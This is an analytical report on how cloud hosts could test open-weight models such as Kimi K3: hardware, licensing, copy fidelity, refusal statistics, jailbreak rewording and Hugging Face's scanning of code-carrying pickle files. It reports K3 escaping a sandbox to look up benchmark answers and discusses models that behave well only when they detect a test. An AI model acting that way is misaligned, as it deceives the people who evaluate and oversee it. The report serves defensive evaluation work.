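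CAISI had gone further with GLM-5.2, covering its capabilities, security and safeguards in a report of 17 July. It found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open models, but NIST cautioned that people who host an open model themselves can get round its safeguards. An insurer choosing between the two models would have had hijacking results for GLM-5.2 but not for K3.

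UK AISI planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were public. These include simulated networks and narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The joint assessment still had "preliminary" in its title after the institutes updated it on 12 August.

Cyber tests can also miss bad behaviour they weren't designed to measure. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. That may worry a company planning to give K3 access to its systems more than a middling score on browser flaws.

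Repeating the network test would not cost much in computing. Ten attempts of 100 million tokens each would use a billion tokens, which would cost between $3,000 and $15,000 at Moonshot's undiscounted prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host using its own machines would probably pay less. Building the simulated network and interpreting what the model does in it are harder. The two institutes had already built their network before K3 came out, which helps explain how they published within a week.

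### How much hardware K3 needs

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its parameters belong to separate groups called experts. It has 896 experts and picks 16 for each token, so it uses only about 104 billion parameters, or 4 percent of the total, at a time. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep all of them loaded.

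How much memory that takes depends on the precision of the weights. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a GPU that many data centres use to run AI models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could hold the weights with almost no room for anything else. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights would need twenty.

Moonshot released K3 in a 4-bit format called MXFP4 and trained the model to work at that precision. But Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the files as 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The files exceed 4 bits per parameter because the format stores an extra scaling number for each small block of weights, and Moonshot presumably kept some parts of the model at higher precision. At that size, the model needs at least twelve H200s.

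| Precision | Size of the weights | Fewest 141 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits (hypothetical) | 0.7 TB | 5 |
| 4 bits exactly | 1.4 TB | 10 |
| The files Moonshot released | 1.56 TB | 12 |
| 8 bits (hypothetical) | 2.8 TB | 20 |

A host also needs working memory for every conversation in progress, and K3 accepts up to a million tokens at once. H200 servers usually hold eight GPUs each, so a company using them would need at least two, with a very fast connection between them. Google Cloud runs K3 across 16 newer GPUs and says the model exceeds the memory of most single machines.

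Newer hardware makes this easier. In a guide republished as HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, Amazon's engineers fit the model onto one rented server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, each with about twice the memory of an H200. Dell's model catalogue lists K3 as compatible with a B300 server that companies can buy. A company can therefore run K3 without a host if it is willing to pay for the machine and the staff to operate it. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few companies to do so because of the computing costs.

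Renting a server to run Kimi K3 makes sense only for companies that use it heavily or have another reason to avoid hosts, such as secrecy. Suppose a suitable server rents for $100 an hour (an illustrative figure), or $2,400 a day. At $15 per million output tokens, the same money would buy 160 million tokens a day from a host. A company that needs 5 million a day would pay the host $75.

### The licence

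K3's licence lets anyone use the model internally for free. But a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together took in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. That total includes revenue unrelated to AI.

This was new. According to Willison, the 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large businesses display the model's name in their products, so hosts could download the files and start selling. Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low" and concludes that practically every cloud company, from Amazon down, will have to make a deal with Moonshot.

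The licence weakens a host's usual freedom to test an open model without asking the developer. Before publishing anything damaging about K3, a large host now has to consider its agreement with Moonshot, and perhaps whether Moonshot will let it sell the next model. The clause also gives Moonshot an opportunity to ask for a quick launch or a say over what the host publishes, though the reporting on these deals mentions no such terms. Moonshot also has its own tool for checking hosts' copies of its models.

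It is unclear whether a large host may test K3 before signing the agreement. The clause covers use "for any commercial purpose", which arguably includes testing a model to decide whether to sell it. A cautious legal department might insist on signing first, and after months of negotiation the host would be less inclined to reject the model. A university or government institute doesn't have this problem because it doesn't sell models.

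The payments to Moonshot could make a host more willing to test. Suppose a host takes in $100 from K3 and spends $50 on running it. If it then owes Moonshot 30 percent of its revenue, its profit drops from $50 to $20, or by 60 percent, so each day of delay costs it less. The host in the earlier example skipped a 20-day test because the test and the delay would cost it $1.5 million and save it only $1.0 million. With payments to Moonshot, its daily loss would fall from $50,000 to $20,000 and the total cost to $0.9 million, so it would run the test. These figures are invented and the margin is only $0.1 million, but they show that a developer's share of revenue doesn't always encourage a host to rush.

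The clause also gives the US government a way to remove K3 from American hosts without testing the model. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that courts might not let the government ban people from downloading and using open weights, because the law may treat the files as exempt information. A signed contract with a Chinese company is much easier to forbid. If the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts that had signed would have to stop dealing with it.

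### K3 on the American clouds

Seven hosts were already selling K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price. By 30 July, three days later, it was on Microsoft Foundry through Fireworks AI, which listed Kimi among more than 20 open models there, according to TechNode. Three days is enough time for a file scan and some automated red teaming, but not for much of the work that the two institutions had left undone.

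TechNode mentions no safety test by either company, and Microsoft's general disclaimer for Fireworks models also covers K3. A Foundry customer would have learned more about K3's safety from the government's web page than from Microsoft.

Google Cloud announced support for K3 as soon as the weights were released. It offered one-click deployment from Model Garden and instructions for customers who wanted to set up the machines themselves. Google advised customers to check that their use complied with Moonshot's licence, and pointed them to general guidance on cost, performance, security and reliability. The announcement did not describe any test of how K3 responds to requests for harmful help.

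Amazon's engineers were similarly brief in their guide to running K3 on AWS. Their instructions end with a step called "Validate", in which the customer sends the model a request and checks that an answer comes back. Nvidia put K3 on its own trial service and told users that the model was ready for commercial use and that another company had developed it.

In late August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, according to China Economic Review's summary of the report, *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Microsoft customers could already buy K3 through Fireworks, so the talks with Microsoft were probably about selling it directly.

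Amazon was the first of the three to complete a deal, as far as the reporting shows. According to *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, a short report by 吕 (2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, K3 became available on Amazon Bedrock on 21 September, and Amazon shares revenue with Moonshot based on how much customers use the model. Moonshot was still pursuing similar deals with other foreign cloud companies.

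Eight weeks had passed since the release of the weights, which was ample time for a serious capability test. The Yicai report covers only the commercial side, so it does not show whether Amazon ran one or spent the time on the contract.

A company can support the release of open weights and still test a model before selling access to it. In July an open letter defended open weights. In a 25 July headline, Yicai counted 25 large companies on that side of the debate and asked why OpenAI and Anthropic were silent. Amazon called in September for rigorous testing of models before release. By then K3's weights had been public for weeks, and the government assessment done before their release had covered only hacking. Amazon could still have applied its standard to its own listing by testing K3 before adding it to Bedrock and by publishing the result.

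### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with a great deal of further training. The new model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 did. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher at the time on the index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

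Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to avoid advancing what freely available models can do. It then measured the effect with an in-house test of how well models exploit real software flaws. The original K3 had solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. After further training, a version trained on the full data solved 90.5 percent, and the version Moonshot released solved 81 percent. Removing the material therefore reduced a 57-point gain by less than 10 points.

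A host that had tested K3 thoroughly in August would therefore have known little about the hacking ability of its October successor. The two models share a name and a design, and a customer with the hardware for K3 can presumably load the new files onto it. If a host had approved "Kimi K3" as a family, its approval would have extended to a model that scored more than twice as high. A sensible rule would require a new test whenever a developer releases new weights.

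Moonshot could make these cuts because it chose what to teach the model. A host receives the finished files and can only accept them, refuse them or put filters around them. But it could check Moonshot's claim by running its own exploit test on the released weights and measuring how much of the missing skill comes back after a little extra training.

As with K3, Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro only through its own services. It had put the weights on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). From then on, AWS and Google customers could run the model on rented machines whether or not either company listed it. The weights came eleven days after launch for K3 and about as long after for K3.1 Pro. Hosts could use that time to prepare their tests and try the model through Moonshot's service, but the most revealing tests would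 have to wait for the weights.

### Ways round a refusal

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google had all tested K3 and declined to host it because of the results, customers could still have used the other hosts on OpenRouter. Most of those charged the same price as Moonshot, so switching would have added little expense beyond the paperwork. A refusal would have much effect only if the smaller American hosts also refused, and they are more numerous and have less reputation to protect.

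The next gap is that customers can run K3 themselves on rented machines. To close it, Amazon and Google would have to withdraw their guides and find out what their customers were running. K3's size makes this a little easier, because AWS requires customers to reserve the large servers that K3 needs and so knows exactly who has them. AWS could question a manageable list of customers, whereas a model that fits on one ordinary GPU could be running almost anywhere. But the list would also include everyone who uses the same servers for something else.

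American companies have no control over foreign hosts. Moonshot sells K3 itself, Alibaba Cloud has listed it, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International announced a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot in July. Many Western companies won't send confidential data to a Chinese provider, but that concern is unlikely to stop someone planning a crime.

A customer can also switch to another model. For ordinary work, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 were both much cheaper than K3. K3 was the strongest open model for hacking in July, but its lead did not last. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's own test, ahead of K3.1 Pro. It is also an open model and, judging by its name, probably a lighter one. Kimi's memory requirements limit misuse only while no smaller open model has the same dangerous abilities.

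Other people can also alter K3. Retraining every parameter in the ordinary way takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 45 TB, which would fill more than 300 H200s. Other methods need far less memory because they train a small addition and leave the original weights unchanged. Once one group publishes an altered version, anyone with suitable hardware can use it. Someone could also compress the weights to 2 bits each so that the model fits on five H200s, though it would make more mistakes.

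Kimi models have also been used to build other AI products. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the AI company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. A host that refused Kimi by name would not have caught Composer 2 or Inkling.

The effect of a refusal depends on which customers find another route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 customers want K3 from the three big catalogues, and that 990 are ordinary companies and 10 are planning attacks. After a refusal, 40 percent of the ordinary companies get K3 elsewhere, while the rest are held back by purchasing rules and confidential data. 90 percent of the attackers also get it elsewhere. The refusal has then kept K3 from 594 ordinary companies and one attacker. Total leakage is only 40.5 percent, so the refusal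 would look successful if every customer were counted equally.

The same refusal can still be worthwhile if the danger is to the ordinary companies themselves, for example because strangers can hijack their agents. Consider a $1.5 million test that would avert $10 million of harm if nobody who was refused the model got it elsewhere. If 90 percent of attackers go elsewhere, the test averts only $1 million of harm from attacks, which is less than it costs. It is clearly worth running to prevent accidents and hijackings at ordinary companies, where it averts $6 million of harm even if 40 percent of them go elsewhere. For K3, the two governments published results on how well it could attack other people's systems, the danger that a host's refusal would reduce least. They published nothing on how easily someone could turn it against the company using it.

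## The same model on different hosts: what a host can test

UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 while Moonshot was the only company running it. An insurer that now buys K3 through Azure gets a copy that Fireworks runs on its own machines. The weights are the same, but Fireworks uses its own software and settings, which may change the model's answers. A safety test of Moonshot's copy is therefore only indirect evidence about the copy the insurer uses, and its value depends on how much the model's behavior varies between hosts.

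### Moonshot's check on other hosts

By 2025 Moonshot AI had noticed that its Kimi K2 model worked better on some hosts than on others. The company complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that customers had no easy way to check this. It published a test of tool calls, which are a model's commands to other software. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tester sends a host the prompts that Moonshot has already run on its own service, then compares the two sets of results.

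The test produces two scores. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that are in the right format. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's copy. It combines precision (the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's copy also made) with recall (the share of Moonshot's calls that the host's copy also made):

similarity = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

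A precision of 82 percent and a recall of 85 percent give a similarity of about 83 percent. Even two faithful copies differ on some requests, because a model's word choice is partly random. For the K2-0905 version, Moonshot accepted any similarity above 80 percent.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists hosts' scores for that version from November 2025. DeepInfra, Fireworks and Novita scored 100 percent on schema accuracy, while Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together scored about 72 percent. Groq's trigger similarity was 69.5 percent and Nebius's was 50.6 percent.

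When only 72 percent of an agent's commands are well formed, the rest usually just fail, which is a nuisance rather than a danger, but the fault could badly mislead a safety test. If a hijacked agent tries to send a phishing email and gets the command's format wrong, the tester may record that the attack failed, even though the agent will become more dangerous once the host fixes the bug.

*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader version of the tool, which Moonshot released alongside Kimi K2.6. A host must first show that its service enforces the right settings. The tool then runs a five-minute test of reading text in images, a harder set of image questions, a maths exam, the tool-call test and a set of programming tasks. Moonshot includes the maths exam because long answers reveal memory bugs and compression damage that don't show up in short ones. None of the checks includes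 a harmful request, so a host could pass them all with a copy of the model that no longer refuses such requests.

Moonshot traced many of the odd scores it heard about to incorrect decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks each token. It now enforces fixed values for these settings on its own service when the model is reasoning. Other differences remained, and Moonshot found they were widespread when it tested a range of hosts.

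*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's post on the blog of the open-source inference engine vLLM, describes a harder case. On 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 valid tool calls, while the engineer's copy of K2-0905, running on vLLM with the public weights, made 218. The main fault was in the prompt template, which wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. vLLM also garbled some empty messages and discarded calls whose labels had an unexpected format. After fixes by the engineer and Moonshot, the copy made about 1,000 valid calls.

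K2 still sometimes called tools that the request had not offered. On Moonshot's service, a component called the Enforcer blocks any token that would lead to such a call. The Enforcer is not part of the weights, so a host that downloads K2 doesn't get it. For an agent connected to email or payments, its absence affects safety as well as quality.

### Why copies differ

Some differences are deliberate. A host may quantize a model to 4 bits, which rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. It may also put a filter in front of the model or add hidden instructions to each conversation. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, conclude that customers cannot tell from a model's name alone what service they will get. They tracked 29 hosts in late 2025, of which 24 offered a DeepSeek model, and found large differences in speed, the length of text accepted and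 the handling of errors, but they did not measure safety.

Large hosts make mistakes too. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared 11 hosts' copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by running the same maths exam 32 times on each. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that six hosts scored 93.3 percent, Amazon 83.3 percent and Azure 80 percent. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7 percent.

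A Microsoft engineer traced Azure's score to an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed the fault, and by 20 August Azure's score had caught up with those of the leading hosts. Amazon's score was then 80 percent, with no public explanation.

If Microsoft had run a capability test on its own copy in the first week, it would have underestimated the model. A host therefore needs to check that its copy is faithful to the original before running other tests.

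The developer's capability score is still a rough upper limit for a hosted copy, because a faulty or compressed copy is usually weaker than the original. The developer's refusal score gives no similar assurance, since a small change can weaken refusals. Only a test at the host, or through its public service, covers the precision, template, settings, filters and hidden instructions that customers get.

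### Comparing copies with statistics

Since the answers are partly random, a tester cannot just ask two copies the same question and look for a difference. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares two samples of text. The tester collects, say, ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy, and the same number from the host. The tester then compares answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same character.

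This gives the average number of matching positions between two trusted answers, between two of the host's answers, and between one of each. The test adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the averages are 12, 14 and 11. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If the copies behaved alike, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

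To learn whether 4 is large, the tester repeats the calculation 1,000 times with both samples drawn from the trusted copy. This shows how far from zero the result can be by chance. If fewer than 1 percent of the repeats give a result of 4 or more, the tester flags the host.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (each one a host's service for one model) at nine hosts in summer 2024. All the endpoints ran Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. The test flagged 11 of them, even though it accepted either full or 16-bit precision as faithful. Perplexity failed every check and Amazon Bedrock failed several, while Azure and Together passed all of them. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.

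A flag means that the text differs, not that it is worse or less safe. The size of the difference was only moderately related to how well the copies wrote code. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Failures can also be intermittent, because a host may run several machines with different settings and send each request to whichever is free. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures a host's average departure from the trusted copy separately from its worst departures. Across seven DeepSeek services, neither measure was closely related to scores on a set of science questions. But where the worst departures were large, success on long computer tasks fell as the tasks gave the model more chances to go wrong, a decline that a host checking only short answers would miss.

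A host may also try to fool outside testers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the text of 8-bit copies from that of the original models, but the classifiers did no better than chance. A host could also mix genuine answers with those of a cheaper model, or recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

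Unofficial resellers seem to substitute models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints at three services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without a documented source. Eleven endpoints failed an identity check. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers that looked more like a small open model's. In trials on endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, the identity check missed 5 percent of substitutions and Gao and colleagues' test missed about 19 percent.

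These resellers are very different from Azure or Bedrock, but their results are still relevant to hosts. Their three versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash were statistically indistinguishable from Google's on a maths exam but differed from it on harmful requests. A host that wants to know whether its copy still refuses harmful requests therefore has to test it with them.

A host that tests itself honestly avoids the difficulties outsiders face, because it can see the model's weights, its settings and the probability it gives to each possible next token. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check that replays a service's answers on a trusted copy of the model and detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. Outsiders can run a version of this check on open models, but customers who distrust a host will want them to run it without warning the host.

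### How compression can change a refusal

Rounding a model's weights changes the probability of every token slightly. The model will still refuse requests it firmly refused before, but its answer may change when it was almost as likely to comply as to refuse.

A fair number of requests are close to the line between what a model refuses and what it answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests that repeated harmful prompts with different random seeds and temperatures (temperature is the main setting for randomness). Models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were highly inconsistent on between 6.7 and 12 percent of prompts, refusing on some runs and not on others. If chance alone can change these answers, compression probably can too. A test that asks each question only once could record a refusal even if the copy refuses only some of the time.

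Small drops in a model's refusal rate matter when users can repeat a request. Suppose the original model refuses a request 99 percent of the time and the compressed copy refuses it 97 percent of the time. Someone who asks 20 times has an 18 percent chance of getting at least one answer from the original and a 46 percent chance from the copy.

It is hard to predict whether a host's copy will be more or less harmful than the original. A compressed copy may refuse less often, but it may also be too damaged to be useful. In Zhang and colleagues' study, where substitution was the likelier cause, some harmfulness scores rose and others fell. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's service and about 0.67 at the resellers. Under another, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, twice the official figure. The lower Gemini scores do not show that the resellers' copies were safer,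 because the same copies got only 37 percent on a medical exam, compared with 84 percent for Google's.

K3 is less exposed to this problem than most models because Moonshot trained it to work at 4-bit precision. A host that compressed it further would need to check its refusals again.

### How many prompts a test needs

Even if a model refuses all 300 harmful prompts that a host sends, its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95 percent confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small p, that limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 refusals in a row put the failure rate below about 1 percent, and 3,000 are needed to put it below 0.1 percent.

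The trials must be independent. If the host asks 30 questions ten times each, it has 300 answers but has sampled only 30 kinds of request. The limit for unseen questions is then closer to 10 percent than 1 percent.

Comparing two copies takes more prompts, since both results are uncertain. Suppose the developer's copy complies with 2 percent of harmful requests, and the host wants to notice if its own copy complies with 5 percent. The number of prompts for each copy is roughly

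n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise. The terms in square brackets come to 0.0671 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 585. The host would expect around 12 harmful answers from the developer's copy and 29 from its own. To detect a rise from 2 to 3 percent, it would need about 3,800 prompts per copy.

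A host with a large catalogue also has to deal with false alarms. If Microsoft ran this comparison on 1,900 faithful copies, about 95 would fail by chance. It could retest those with new prompts, and about five would fail again.

### Attackers who adapt

Both calculations assume that future requests resemble the test prompts. But attackers reword a request until it works, and then share the wording.

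*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives an idea of how much wording matters. On two standard sets of harmful prompts, three large commercial models gave unsafe answers 2.5 to 5.5 percent of the time. When the researchers rewrote harmful requests in various styles for Qwen3, a family of open models, the most effective style produced unsafe answers 93 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the model's size and whether it reasoned before answering. Because these are different models, the gap overstates the effect of rewording alone. But a host that ran 300 trials in ordinary wording without an unsafe answer would still learn little about how the model responds to a style the host hadn't tried.

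Even without a clever style, an attacker who makes 300 attempts on a model that fails 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

To learn about attackers, a host has to employ some or write a program that changes its prompts in response to each refusal. The useful result is the time and skill an attack took. A customer can learn more about a determined attacker from "two experts failed in 40 hours" than from a defect rate of 0.3 percent, though the experts' result is harder to compare between models.

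### What a host could afford

The computing for the simpler tests is cheap. Gao and colleagues' three sets of prompts cost $0.14, $0.83 and $0.93 to run at the most expensive endpoint. Even at those prices, running all three on 1,900 models would cost about $3,600. For the refusal comparison, generating 585 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $9 per copy at K3's price. The grader would add to that cost, and people would have to check some of its grades, because Microsoft found errors in its own automated test.

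Moonshot's full verifier needs more compute. A run took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, or 240 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is $600 for one model and about $1.1 million for 1,900. Most models in a catalogue are much smaller than Kimi, so the total would be lower, but a host would also need reference results for each model.

| Test | Cost or effort for one model | Realistic coverage |
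|---|---|---|
| Comparison of ordinary text | under $2 in Gao and colleagues' audits | whole catalogue |
| Comparison of refusals | about $9 per copy at K3's price, plus grading | whole catalogue |
| Moonshot's verifier | 240 GPU-hours | popular or agent-capable models |
| Simulated network attack | $3,000 to $15,000 in tokens for K3, plus experts | the most capable models |
| Expert jailbreaking or weapons tests | mostly specialists' time | a few models a year |

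The last two rows require specialists, and few can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. Some of the relevant questions are also classified, so a host may need a government's help. Any scheme for testing a whole catalogue needs a way to choose which models these specialists examine.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for sorting open-weight models into tiers by risk. It found that among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, some were about 400 times the size of others. Treating these alike would be wasteful. The paper was written for developers and governments deciding whether to release weights, but a host could sort its catalogue the same way.

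A model's size is easy to measure but doesn't always reflect its capabilities. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is probably smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet it scored higher on Moonshot's exploit test. Microsoft used popularity to choose which models got its deeper file checks, but popularity is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a model.

A better method would start with an automatic screen, in which the host runs every new model on a few hours' worth of hacking, biology and agent tasks and compares its scores with those of models that experts have already examined. A model that scored well below one anyone can already download could be approved after these automatic tests alone, since refusing it would hardly limit attackers. A model that scored near or above the best so far would go to experts. Models that customers connect to email, payments or code would also be tested for hijacking,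 whatever their hacking scores, because a hijacked model endangers the customer.

If 5 percent of a 1,900-model catalogue reached the expert tier, that would be 95 models, close to the 100 or so operations that Microsoft's red team ran in 2025. That team is already busy with other work, so Microsoft would need something like a second one. The workload could be smaller, however, because many catalogue entries are variants of one another and hosts could share capability results for identical weights.

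### When to test again

How much a host should retest depends on what has changed. New weights from the developer need the full process for their tier, as the jump in hacking ability from K3 to K3.1 Pro showed. If the host changes only the precision, the template or the inference engine, the earlier capability results still give a rough upper limit, and a fidelity test plus the refusal comparison should be enough. A new filter needs another safeguard test.

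Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on its own data, is harder to check because the host may never look at the result. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety this way without noticing, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. A host could run its refusal prompts automatically before deploying any fine-tuned model. It could also repeat the capability screen if the training data concerned hacking or biology, but it would have to inspect the customer's data to find out.

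Hosts also need to notice changes that nobody announces. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) presents a method that tracks the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Only 23 percent of the OpenRouter endpoints the researchers could reach returned these probabilities, so outsiders can't use the method everywhere. A host can read the probabilities on its own machines and could set an alarm that triggers a new test. An alarm this sensitive would also go off for harmless updates, so the host would want to run a quick comparison before asking anyone to investigate.

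### Models that recognise a test

Cai and colleagues describe a cheating host that sends test questions to one model and everything else to another. Wu and colleagues write this as a simple rule, in which a classifier decides whether each request is part of an audit. They propose generating fresh questions, which stops a host from memorising answers, but the host may still recognise the style of a test.

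A single model can do something similar without any help from the host. If it has learned in training to tell artificial situations from real ones, it may refuse a harmful request in a test but comply when a customer makes the same request, or hide an ability it would otherwise show. A fidelity test can't detect this, because the developer's copy and the host's copy behave the same way. Running more prompts doesn't help either, because the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only under test conditions.

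One advantage hosts have is that they know what real requests look like. A host could build tests from the length, layout and tools of ordinary traffic, and replace fictional companies and obviously fake passwords with more believable ones. It could also compare how the model behaves in tests and in use. But that would mean reading customers' prompts and answers, which AWS and Fireworks have largely promised not to do. A host could use logs that customers volunteered, but people planning an attack would be unlikely to share theirs.

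With open weights, a host could also look for signals inside the model that appear when it is given an obvious test, then suppress them and see whether the model's answers change. This is research-level work, and a negative result might only mean that the host looked for the wrong signal.

Cai and colleagues discuss special hardware that can prove which model a machine is running. It would stop a host from swapping models after an audit, though the model would run more slowly. However, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the hardware check too.

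## Hugging Face's automatic scanning of uploaded models

Hugging Face scans every file uploaded to its hub, which is the closest thing in AI distribution to a default test of every model. The scanner reads the file without running the model, so the model cannot recognise a test and behave better, but the scan also reveals almost nothing about how the model behaves.

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion in September. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that the hub has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Hugging Face stores most of these models and leaves others to run them. Hosts and private users download a model from the same page, so a warning there can reach all of them.

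### How a model file can carry code

Many models come in a Python format called pickle, which stores data as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. One instruction fetches a function from the software on the user's machine, and another runs it. Whoever writes the file chooses the function, so the file can start a program as soon as someone opens it. The demonstration file in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* prints a taunt and then loads its data as usual, so a user would not notice a similar file that ran its code silently.

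Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores model weights without executable code. But pickle is still widely used, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), and some other formats can carry code too.

### What the scan does

Hugging Face runs a scan each time an owner adds or changes a file, and the scan usually takes a few minutes. It uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program, to look for known malware. A second scan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them, lists the functions they would import, and highlights any that look suspicious. ClamAV used to miss malicious pickles, but Cisco has since extended it to detect them in milliseconds.

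Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also run their own scanners on the hub. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, announced that its results would also appear on the hub, where users can see them before downloading. The VirusTotal coverage extends to over 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories (folders that each hold one project's files), according to Carreira and Quintero in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*.

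A file that passes the scan gets an "ok" badge, and one found unsafe gets an "infected" badge. A file with no badge may still be queued, or its scan may have failed. If any file is unsafe, the whole repository shows a warning. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company then advises the owner to remove the file. The page doesn't mention blocking downloads automatically, and Hugging Face tells users that they are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

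Automatic blocking is available further along the supply chain. Protect AI and JFrog sell it to companies. Google refuses to deploy a model from its own catalogue over the kind of finding that only triggers a warning on Hugging Face.

### How many flags are real

By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or about 3.7 percent of the repositories if each model has its own repository. Most of these issues were probably not attacks, because Protect AI flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for.

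JFrog checked the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and found that over 96 percent were false alarms. Many contained a common Python function that attackers can abuse but legitimate libraries also use. In its March 2025 announcement, JFrog added that more than 28,000 models carried the milder label "suspicious", including one with 3 million downloads a month. Users who see that label on popular, harmless models will learn to ignore it. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, so it had a reason to make the existing ones look bad. But Hugging Face agrees that code inside model weights is not always malicious, and its *Third-party scanner* page lists reducing false alarms as the aim of adding JFrog's tool.

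The newest count is much smaller because it covers only proven attacks of a particular kind. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher searched all 3,273,389 public model repositories for hidden instructions and programs. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. The number of victims may be lower than the title suggests, since one person can download a model several times.

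False alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are this rare. If a scanner caught all five models but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless repositories, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms, and more than 99.8 percent of its warnings would be wrong. A hub that automatically deleted everything its scanner flagged would delete mostly harmless models.

### What the scanners missed

In an early audit, Protect AI found 3,354 models that could run code. Hugging Face's scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. At the time, Hugging Face checked only pickle files for dangerous functions. In October 2024, it added Protect AI's scanner, which covers more formats. Protect AI also pays outside researchers to find ways past the scanner, and had processed more than 200 of their reports by April 2025.

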